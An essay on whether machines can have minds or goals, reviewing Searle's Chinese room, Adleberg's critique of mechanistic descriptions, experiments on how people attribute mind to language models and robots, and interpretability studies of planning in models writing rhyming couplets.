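In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who understands English but no Chinese, in a room with a long list of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the man follows the instructions to send back sensible replies. Searle concluded that giving the right replies isn't enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, which Searle called absurd.

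### Adleberg's argument

Adleberg argues that such thought experiments are "rigged" by the way they describe their machines. The argument has two premises:

1. Whether a description of a system is mechanistic influences our intuitions about whether the system could be conscious.
2. Whether a description of a system is mechanistic is irrelevant to whether the system is in fact conscious.

Adleberg therefore concludes that our intuitions about systems described in this way are not a reliable guide to whether they are conscious. If this is right, it gives us the reason Block said we lacked for disregarding the intuition about China.

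Adleberg supports the first premise by arguing that a mechanistic description makes people less likely to see a system as an agent, and that people rarely think of something as conscious unless they see it as an agent.

For the first step, Adleberg cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. When 34 people wrote down what happened, 33 described the shapes as agents. The other used geometrical terms but once called a triangle "he". Shapes that drift in a straight line at a constant speed don't usually have this effect. Adleberg suggests that people attribute agency when they can find no obvious mechanical explanation for a movement. Yet the viewers talked about agents even though they knew they were watching shapes in a film. A mechanism may have to be evident in the behaviour itself, or in the story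 being told, before it has much effect. Adleberg's other evidence is the 2007 comparison of neural and psychological causes and the brain-scanning experiments on social and mechanical reasoning, neither of which included questions about consciousness.

The second step relies on the AGENCY model, which Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols proposed in 2011. In this model, simple cues such as eyes and movement without an obvious physical cause lead people to treat something as an agent. They then expect it to pursue goals and feel inclined to think it is conscious. To test the model, the researchers gave people two seconds to judge whether a thing had a given property. People attributed anger, happiness or pain to insects in 70% of trials, but to plants in only 10% and to vehicles in 6%. They also took longer to deny that insects had such feelings than to deny that vehicles did.

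These results fit the model, but insects differ from plants and vehicles in many ways besides the cues of agency. The results may simply reflect people's knowledge that insects are animals. Robots are harder for the model to explain. In Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey, people rated a robot as having moderate agency but very little capacity to feel. If knowing that a robot is a mechanism made it seem unconscious by making it seem less like an agent, we would expect both ratings to be low.

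Adleberg replies that people's general knowledge of robots leads them to override a first impression. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably take R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for a conscious agent. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why people who know about robots more readily deny that they have feelings than that they make plans. Learning that something is a machine may reduce the experience people attribute to it much more than the agency.

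The nation of China may also seem mindless for a reason unrelated to mechanism. David Barnett argued in 2008 that people find it hard to think of anything made up of other things as conscious. A pair of people doesn't seem to have a mind of its own. Adleberg cites an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres in which viewers attributed intentions and desires to groups of shapes that moved together, and counted each group as one character. Adleberg also points out that a candlestick seems just as simple on a table as it does dancing in a cartoon, but only the dancing one seems conscious. These examples favour the AGENCY model, although the viewers may have seen each group of shapes as a single object. Barnett's account would also cast doubt on the thought experiments, since he thinks the intuition behind them is false.

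Adleberg sees no evidence that philosophers' intuitions about consciousness are more reliable than other people's, and suspects that commitment to a theory could make them less so. This is a reply to a further objection, that philosophers are experts who can ignore irrelevant details. Expertise does protect neuroscientists from irrelevant information about the brain, but they can check their explanations against results, while nobody has an independent way to check whether the nation of China is conscious.

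### Can a mechanism be evidence against a mind?

Adleberg supports the second premise by pointing out that any system, conscious or not, has a mechanistic description. A human being, for example, is also a collection of cells whose behaviour depends on roughly a hundred billion neurons. Adleberg compares our ways of thinking about minds and mechanisms to an infrared detector and a microphone that share one power supply. The detector is off while the microphone is on, so we can't use the detector's lack of a signal to judge whether there is infrared light.

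This argument is persuasive if its premise concerns only the kind of description. Nobody loses consciousness because a physiologist has described them. But a mechanistic description also contains information that can be relevant. In 1952 Turing and the mathematician Max Newman discussed a machine that would converse by looking up replies in an enormous table. If we learned that a room answered Chinese questions this way, we would have good reason to doubt that it had worked out its answers, as we would with a student who had copied them. Learning how Deep Blue chose its moves gave people good reason to expect that it couldn't explain checkmate.

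Adleberg's argument is strongest when applied to Leibniz's mill. As with explaining away, a mechanism counts against a mind only if it is more likely to be present without a mind than with one. We would expect to find parts pushing one another inside a creature whether or not it perceives, so finding them is not evidence either way. Leibniz's example even starts from a human body, which we already know can perceive.

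Adleberg's argument is harder to apply to Block's nation of China, in which citizens take the place of neurons. A functionalist thinks that only the organisation of the system matters, and the nation has the same organisation as a mind. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on biology will regard the use of citizens as strong evidence that the nation isn't conscious. Block and the functionalists therefore disagree about whether the mechanism is relevant, and Adleberg can't settle that disagreement by assuming that a description of the mechanism is irrelevant.

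Searle's description of his Chinese room leaves out most of what we would need to know to judge whether the room understands Chinese. A "very long list of instructions" might be a table of stored replies, or it might reproduce every step by which a Chinese speaker's brain produces an answer. These mechanisms could have very different implications for whether the room understands. If readers are equally sure in both cases that it understands nothing, they are probably reacting to the kind of description rather than its content, as Adleberg suspects.

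Adleberg proposed, but did not carry out, an experiment that would help separate these influences. All participants would read the same mechanistic description of the Chinese room. Some would see pictures of the man inside consulting his instructions, and others would see pictures of the room from outside as it converses with Chinese speakers. Any difference in how readily the two groups attributed feelings to the room would then have to come from what the pictures drew their attention to.

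Even if the intuition that these systems lack consciousness were reliable, it would not show that they lack goals. Block also imagined a robot whose head contains billions of tiny people who together duplicate the functions of a human brain. The robot would behave much like a person, so the best way to predict where it will go next would be to consider what it wants, whether or not it feels anything.

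## Do people attribute less mind to AI when told how it works?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) described large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to people in different ways and asked what the models are capable of. People who were told how the models generate text attributed about as much mind to them as people who were told nothing. Only describing the models as companions clearly changed the ratings, and it raised them.

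### Three videos about language models

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos were based on Dennett's three stances and shared a narrator, an introduction and a section on how language models learn from huge amounts of text.

In the machine video, the narrator explained next-token prediction, calling it "next word prediction". Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, picks one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the", for example, it might pick "beach" or "mountains". In the tool video, the narrator listed uses for the models and gave tips on writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model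 with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups combined. An earlier paper by Chen and colleagues on the same participants, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), reports higher averages for each group only because it sorted the capacities differently, which changed how much each one counted.

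| Capacities | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body (such as feeling tired, having intentions) | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Heart (such as feeling embarrassed, holding beliefs) | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind (such as knowing things, working toward a goal) | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Average of the three | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The machine group gave the lowest ratings in every row, but its differences from the no-video group were small enough to be due to chance. Of the 0.57-point gap between the machine and companion groups, 0.48 points came from the companion video raising ratings. If Chen and colleagues had left out the no-video group, a reader might have concluded from this gap that mechanistic explanations make people see less mind in AI.

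The narrator of the companion video called language models "social and intelligent beings" and mentioned five of the 40 capacities, such as having a personality. Some participants may simply have repeated what they heard, but the video also raised ratings of the other 35 capacities, from 2.66 to 3.05, so people drew conclusions that went beyond its script.

### Why the machine video made so little difference

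Ratings for many of the capacities were already too low to fall much. Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities by how people's ratings varied together. On a scale that starts at 1, the emotional group averaged 1.75 and the physiological group 1.12. The emotional group included having intentions, thoughts, beliefs and free will. Most participants already thought that language models have little capacity for intentions, so the experiment could not easily have detected a drop in that rating, which is the closest to an attribution of agency.

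Cognitive capacities, by contrast, averaged 4.60, which left plenty of room for a drop, but the machine video had almost no effect on similar items. In the table, the machine group's average for the mind capacities is only 0.04 points below the no-video group's. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.26 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so a large drop is unlikely.

A small effect is still possible. Chen and colleagues planned for at least 90 people per group, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation 90% of the time. With their actual groups of about 117, they would have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about a third of the time. Many of the effects of neural explanations on judgments of people are about that size.

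The video may also have told people little they didn't already assume. About 86% of participants had used ChatGPT at least a few times, and many had probably heard that it is a computer program trained on text. If the people who watched no video already thought of language models as machines, the two groups being compared had much the same view.

Parts of the script could even have raised ratings. The narrator said that a human would need thousands of years to read as much text as a model learns from, and described a stage of "context understanding" in which the model "pays attention" to clues. "Attention" is a technical term for a mathematical operation, but viewers also know it as something minds do. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 versus 4.48 out of 7), so the explanation can't have disenchanted them much.

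Participants may also have had no good reason to change their ratings, because a mechanism can be the way a system exercises a capacity. The narrator explained that each predicted word becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A viewer could reasonably take this as explaining how a model keeps track of what it has written, rather than as evidence that it doesn't. This reasoning may not apply to intentions, since a viewer might think a system could predict words without having any.

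The machine video gave a mechanistic explanation that was only mildly deflationary. The narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but not that they therefore lack thoughts or intentions. People who call a model "just next-token prediction" usually mean that the mechanism is a reason to deny it a mind. Chen and colleagues didn't test how persuasive that argument is when someone makes it openly.

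### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people and asked about ten of the capacities. The companion video raised ratings again. This time participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the government has completely banned diving there.

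The videos did not affect overall agreement with Theta, which was about 75% in every group, but they did affect how people responded to contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% among those who had watched the machine video. Chen and colleagues had preregistered the test of this interaction, which was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

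The machine video therefore seems to have made people more sensitive to contradictions without making them distrust Theta in general. Perhaps learning that a model produces text one word at a time made them less inclined to assume that a confidently written paragraph must make sense as a whole. They could have learned this without changing their minds about whether the model has intentions.

The extra caution could not help participants much in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants chose the correct answer about 45% of the time in both cases. If contradictory answers are more often wrong in ordinary use, the same caution would help more there.

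Using Theta may have changed some people's ratings, although the machine video had not. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average rating of cognitive capacities was 5.83 for those who gave it before using Theta and 5.41 for those who gave it afterwards. Among people who had watched the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. A drop would be reasonable, since seeing a model make mistakes is evidence about what it can do. However, there was no significant drop in the whole sample (p = 0.17), so the drops in these two groups may be due to chance.

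People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models also agreed with Theta more often. Ratings of emotional capacities, which here included intentions, did not predict agreement. People deciding whether to believe an answer presumably care more about whether the system has knowledge than whether it has intentions.

### Agent or instrument

A writer can make an AI system seem more or less like an agent without explaining how it works. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested this with a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" and "made an error". In the instrument version, it "was designed to provide" good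 advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" it.

The analysis included 122 students, who rated responsibility from 1 to 100. Their average rating for the AI was 49.9 with the agent wording and 49.1 with the instrument wording. But students who rated their own experience with AI as low did seem to hold the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor had predicted this, reasoning that people who lack a clear idea of how AI works will adopt whichever picture the wording suggests, whereas experience "inoculates" people against the wording's influence.

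This result only weakly supports their theory. By a common rule of thumb, a p-value of 0.032 corresponds to odds of at most about 3.3 to 1 in favour of an effect, before considering how plausible the effect was beforehand. Petersen and Almor also tested whether wording affected how responsible students held the company and the patients, which made it more likely that they would find a significant result by chance. They excluded 35 of the 157 students they recruited, because these students didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. They didn't calculate in advance how many students they needed, and instead defended their sample size by showing that the estimated effect barely changed as they added the last 15 students. But adding one person to a sample of over 100 rarely changes any estimate much.

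The interaction also fits Petersen and Almor's theory poorly. Less experienced students gave higher ratings in the agent version, but the two averages are almost equal, so more experienced students must have given lower ratings. Petersen and Almor do report a trend in that direction. Under their theory, though, people with a settled idea of how AI works should ignore the wording, not respond to it in the opposite way. Few of the students had much experience anyway. The median rating of their own experience was 10 out of 100, and the most common was 0.

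Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording led people to hold the company less responsible, but the company's simple average responsibility rating was higher for the agent version (72.1) than for the instrument version (69.3). Their conclusion relies on a statistical model that includes the interaction between wording and experience. In such a model, the main effect of wording describes people at one particular level of experience, so it doesn't show that the agent wording made people hold the company less responsible on average.

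Petersen and Almor support their theory with a similar pair of results about robots. In 2022, Kopp and colleagues found that factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5 is switched to idle mode". In 2023, the same researchers did not find this effect among technology students. The students' greater experience with robots might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different methods.

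Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested how wording affects trust, using a much larger sample of 954 people. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two drones or two personal assistants. For each pair, participants saw one product described in humanlike terms and the other in more technical terms, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better results. The researchers randomly varied which product had the humanlike description.

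For both questions, people chose the product with the humanlike description 51% of the time, not significantly different from half. Preferences varied by product. In the first of the two studies, when people chose for themselves, 57% chose the humanlike description of a system that makes recommendations, but only 43% chose it for a drone. Many comments were about the products rather than the wording. For example, one participant said they would trust AI more "to transport goods than people".

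Trust is a poor guide to attributions of agency. A person might trust a drone less because they think it pursues goals. Inie and colleagues also counted terms such as "neural nets" and "synapses" as humanlike, because they compare a computer to a body. But in experiments on human behaviour, talk of neurons counts as mechanistic, and it made the Ertans seem less free. The same word can therefore have opposite effects on how mechanical something sounds, depending on whether it describes a person or a machine.

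### Two captions for a robot

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) measured how readily people give mentalistic explanations of a robot's behaviour. The researchers showed 106 Italians 34 short photo stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. Under each story, participants used a slider to choose between a mechanistic caption, which referred to something like calibration, and a mentalistic one, which referred to something like curiosity. Scores ranged from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

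The average was 40.7, slightly on the mechanistic side, but averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 27 favoured mentalistic captions on average. Everyone knew that iCub was a robot, so this knowledge alone does not stop people from preferring explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* reports that, in a later version of the test, people chose such explanations less often when the robot was alone than when it was with people.

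But the test can't show whether a mechanistic explanation reduces an attribution of agency, because its slider doesn't let people fully endorse both kinds of explanation. McClure found the same flaw in older research on discounting. People taking the test tended to move the slider towards one end or the other. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that people may lack words for anything between a mindless object and an intentional agent.

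In other experiments, researchers tell adults what they are interacting with. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes studies in which participants believe they are dealing with either a pre-programmed machine or another human. These studies can show how much it matters to people whether they think they are dealing with a mind. They can't isolate the effect of learning about a mechanism, because one group thinks its partner is a person. It would be better to tell both groups that their partner is a robot and explain to only one how its program works.

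### What children make of a robot's limits

Research with children comes closer to that comparison. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 children aged eight and nine met a small humanoid robot called Nao. Earlier research had suggested that telling children about a robot's mechanical nature doesn't make it seem less humanlike to them. The researchers instead told some of the children what the robot lacks, including intelligence, emotions and consciousness of itself.

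This approach seems to have had more effect. Caroline van Straten's thesis, as summarised by the University of Amsterdam (2021), concludes that being open about a robot's lack of psychological capacities and autonomy can somewhat change how children see and relate to it. In another experiment, 168 children aged seven to ten met a robot that a person controlled either secretly or openly. When the control was open, the children thought the robot less autonomous and less humanlike, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much.

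The operator's goals explain a remote-controlled robot's movements, so those movements are poor evidence that the robot has goals of its own. The children who learned about the remote control were therefore right to think the robot less autonomous. The other children learned directly that it had no emotions. Neither group had to infer anything from a neutral account of sensors and motors. This may be why both interventions worked better than explanations of a robot's mechanical nature, and it may also help explain why the machine video had so little effect.

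Children's feelings about a robot don't depend entirely on what they believe about it. Van Straten found that children may see a robot as a potential friend even when they know its limitations and how it works. Descriptions can also have the opposite effect. *The Minds That Matter* reports that children who heard that a robot had any kind of humanlike mind thought it more similar to themselves and liked it more, much as the companion video raised adults' ratings.

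There is only weak evidence that teaching children to program makes robots seem less like agents to them. *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023) reports that children who had just had a coding lesson, and had only seen pictures and a short description of a robot called mBot, attributed few desires or intentions to it. Children who had used mBot attributed more. The researchers did not randomly assign the children, and the groups differed in whether they had seen the robot move. Movement is one of the strongest cues to agency, so the low ratings may have had nothing to do with the coding lesson.

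*Investigating Mental Representations about Robots in Preschool Children* (2018) describes a similar change among children aged three to six. About 64% of their drawings showed humanlike robots, and the share fell after the children were interviewed about robotics. No comparison group drew robots again without the interview, and a child can draw a boxy robot and still believe it wants things.

### Knowledge and use

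If explanations lower attributions of mind, people who know more about AI might already attribute less mind to it. Surveys give conflicting answers.

| Source | Measure of knowledge or use | Judgment | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | Self-rated experience with AI | Responsibility of an AI | More experience, less responsibility |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Frequency of using ChatGPT | Consciousness of ChatGPT | More use, more consciousness |
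| Inie and colleagues | Computer knowledge | Preference for humanlike descriptions | None found |
| Marchesi and colleagues | Familiarity with robots | Preference for mentalistic captions | None found |

Among Petersen and Almor's students, experience correlated at −0.29 with how responsible they held the AI, with a 95% interval of about −0.44 to −0.12. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 59.6 out of 100, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8. This is firmer evidence than the interaction with wording, because it doesn't require comparing one small subgroup with another. Still, people can think an AI acts on goals without holding it responsible for a death, as many do with a dog or a young child.

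Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a 2024 study. Two thirds thought ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, and people who used it more often were more likely to think so. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes the same result more cautiously, saying that most participants gave at least some probability to ChatGPT being conscious.

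These two findings can both be true because using a chatbot often exposes people to a lot of fluent conversation without teaching them how it works. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* cites research by Kang and colleagues showing that people see more consciousness in a language model's text when it includes self-reflection or expressions of the model's own emotions. Frequent users presumably see more text of this kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people normally treat language as an expression of someone's beliefs and intentions, so knowing that they are talking to a computer may not stop them from responding to it as if it had a mind.

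The causation could also run the other way, and none of these surveys can rule that out. People who readily think of ChatGPT as conscious may enjoy talking to it more and so use it more often. Students who consider AI a mere tool may be more likely to take an interest in computing and then rate their experience as high.

The null results are not decisive either. Only 17 of Marchesi and colleagues' participants had any familiarity with robots. They averaged 36.7 on the scale, compared with 41.5 for the rest. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Inie and colleagues had a large sample, but they measured whether computer knowledge changed which description people preferred, not how much mind people attributed to the products.

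Average ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in Chen and colleagues' first sample, in November 2024, to 5.22 in their second, in August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But the first sample excluded people who said they knew a fair amount about AI, while the second excluded people who used language models more than twice a week. If frequent users attribute more mind to AI, as Colombatto and Fleming's survey suggests, excluding them could have lowered the second sample's ratings even if nobody's views had changed.

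## Does next-token prediction rule out goals?

Critics who call a language model "just next-token prediction" correctly describe how it outputs text and how developers first train it. But the phrase doesn't describe the process that training has produced inside the model, and whether the model chooses its words to bring about some outcome depends on that process.

### An output format and a training objective

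A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. This output format does not rule out goals. A novelist also types one character at a time, whether or not she knows how the chapter will end.

The format doesn't even narrow down what kind of process is writing. By the rules of probability, the chance of any text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

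P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Some set of next-token probabilities therefore describes the output of any writer exactly, including a writer with goals.

"Next-token prediction" is also the name of the objective in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers give the model existing text and calculate a loss, which is lower if the model predicted the text better:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

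Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave the actual second token, and so on. If the model gave the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30, using natural logarithms. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that a model starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly at each of billions of steps to bring the predictions closer to the actual text.

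The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and −log 0.1 is again 2.30. Lowering the loss summed over tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole passage. Anything that helps predict how a passage continues can lower the loss, including information about where the passage is heading.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that critics often confuse teacher forcing with generating text one token at a time, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes. They also warn that a system could beat humans at predicting the next token and still plan poorly. This gives some support to dismissing models as next-token predictors, since pretraining may be a bad way to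 produce a planner. But that is a testable claim about what this kind of training tends to produce.

After pretraining, developers train the model on other objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to a prompt, and a second model learns to predict such rankings. Developers then use the second model's scores to train the first model to produce answers with a higher average score. The score can also come from a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either way, each score applies to a whole answer, and no existing text supplies the correct next token. An early token becomes more likely if answers containing it tend to score well, though the text that earns the score may come hundreds of tokens later.

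Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) conclude in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is now often factually wrong to say that developers train language models only to predict the next token. They add that pretraining still accounted for the vast majority of the data and computing power when they wrote.

Training a model on the results of its answers doesn't prove that it aims at those results. Scott Alexander draws a parallel with humans in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Evolution shaped the human brain to promote reproduction, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy. A training objective can make some processes more likely to develop, but one has to study the trained system to know which process did.

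### Two ways to give directions

Two hypothetical programs direct people to a railway station, one token at a time. One contains a table that lists the next token for every street and every set of directions given so far. The other searches a map for the shortest route before it outputs a word. On an ordinary day they give identical directions, so they would have the same loss on a record of past directions.

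Then the council closes a bridge, and someone enters the closure into both programs. The first program still sends people to the bridge because its table has no entry for the closure, while the second finds another route. We can predict how the second program will handle closures it has never encountered if we assume it aims to get people to the station. Assuming the same about the first program would mislead us. The two programs have the same output format but differ in goal-directedness.

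No real language model could be a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token inputs, but the models that Millière and Buckner discuss have only 10¹⁰ to 10¹² adjustable parameters. A model must therefore compute its answers to most inputs. It might still do this with shallow rules that work for common inputs and fail for unusual ones.

Different kinds of process can predict the next token, so calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't identify which kind it uses. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why they are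 good at different things.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets offer a simple test of whether a model plans ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, in which the model selects the second line's rhyme in advance and picks the other tokens to lead up to it, from improvising, in which it selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

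In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a particular concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had previously guessed that the model was improvising.

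The researchers tested whether these features mattered by changing them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

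Three studies in 2026 looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the three, tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between, for example, first lines that rhyme with "pain" and first lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity at one token at the end of a first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one.

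Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such wording prepares for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Planning was generally stronger in larger models and in those with further training to follow instructions.

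Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning. They argue that reading a future word from a model's activity isn't enough to show planning, since one could also predict the output of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They count it as planning only if an internal representation of the word causes the model to produce it later and also shapes the words before it.

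Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to produce "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was correct. Suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, as one would expect if the model had planned the noun. With couplets, steering the larger models changed the rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the models adjusted the preceding words to lead up to the new rhyme.

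The two studies may disagree about couplets because of their methods. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compared different wordings while steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering could have hidden a small contribution from the wording.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where models hold information about a couplet's rhyme. In the largest models of three families, they could read the rhyme from activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Those models may still prepare for a rhyme,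 since the steering that Maar and colleagues applied at that last word also changed the wording of the second line.

Some next-token predictors therefore choose words partly to reach a later word, which refutes the argument that a system can't look ahead because it outputs one token at a time. It is less clear how often or how far ahead they do so. A rhyme is a small goal that lasts for one line, and these results don't show that a model has aims that persist through a conversation. The open models are also small, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more than pretraining does. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, whereas a model training on its own outputs has to continue from the "a".

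### The best case for deflation

The most careful sceptics identify something specific that language models lack. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In a 2021 paper, Bender and other colleagues wrote that a model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any model of what the reader is thinking, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

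The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a related argument in 2024. Suppose we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". In his view, we have really asked which words are likely to follow our question, given the statistics of human writing. The answer is true because of what happened on the Moon, but a model on its own cannot check its words against the Moon or anything else. It contains knowledge much as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes what is printed in it.

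Shanahan worries that humanlike descriptions lead people to overestimate or underestimate what models can do, and he recommends emphasizing next-token prediction as a remedy. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment took roughly this approach, but it did not clearly reduce how much mind viewers attributed to the models.

Shanahan leaves open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He distinguishes the bare model from the system that contains it, and thinks that talk of belief becomes more appropriate when the system can consult outside sources, process images or control a robot. By this standard, a system that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program is a better candidate for having beliefs than a bare model, because something outside the text can show that the system was wrong.

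He also replies to people who point to later training. For a model trained on human preferences, he says, the question changes only slightly, to which words that raters would approve of are likely to come next. This fairly describes the output. But words that raters would approve of are chosen for their result, so he concedes much of what the critics of "just next-token prediction" wanted to establish.

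These writers were mainly concerned with meaning, knowledge and belief. A similar argument against goals might start from the fact that people with goals wrote the training text. A system that models this text well will produce purposeful sentences whether or not it has purposes, so those sentences are poor evidence that it has any. This argument is sound, though limited. If a model writes that it is determined to fix a bug, it may only be continuing the text as a programmer would.

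What a system achieves is better evidence of whether it has goals than what it writes about itself. If it keeps revising a program in response to errors nobody has seen before until the program works, we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it aims at a working program. Goal-directedness, as defined here, means that behaviour can be predicted in this way. The system counts as goal-directed even if it is only imitating a persistent programmer, because an imitation that reliably fixes new bugs gets the same results as a real programmer. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pain, because a system might perfectly imitate someone reporting pain without feeling any.

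### Do the explanations compete?

Millière and Buckner think many arguments against language models rest on what they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some mental capacity merely because its operations can be described in simpler, less abstract terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. A valid argument would also have to show that systems that work this way can't have the capacity. There is no such evidence for pianos, and we can hear that they produce harmony.

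In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a version of this argument that appeals to how a model's behaviour originates. On this version, next-token prediction already explains everything a model does, so there is no need to mention beliefs or desires. They reply that the argument works only if the mechanistic explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs and desires, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and only if the mechanistic explanation is better.

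They doubt that the explanations usually compete. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model needs the answer to the sum, and to predict the end of a syllogism, it needs the conclusion. Predicting the next token in varied text involves many different tasks, some of which involve reasoning. A model might not learn to reason from them, but the training objective doesn't rule this out.

They also question whether the mechanistic explanation is better. It is simpler, because it mentions no mental states. But one can say that a model was only predicting tokens whether it solves a puzzle or fails, so the explanation gives no reason to expect one result over the other. Someone who attributes a particular capacity to the model has to predict that it will succeed on other problems that require that capacity, and may turn out to be wrong.

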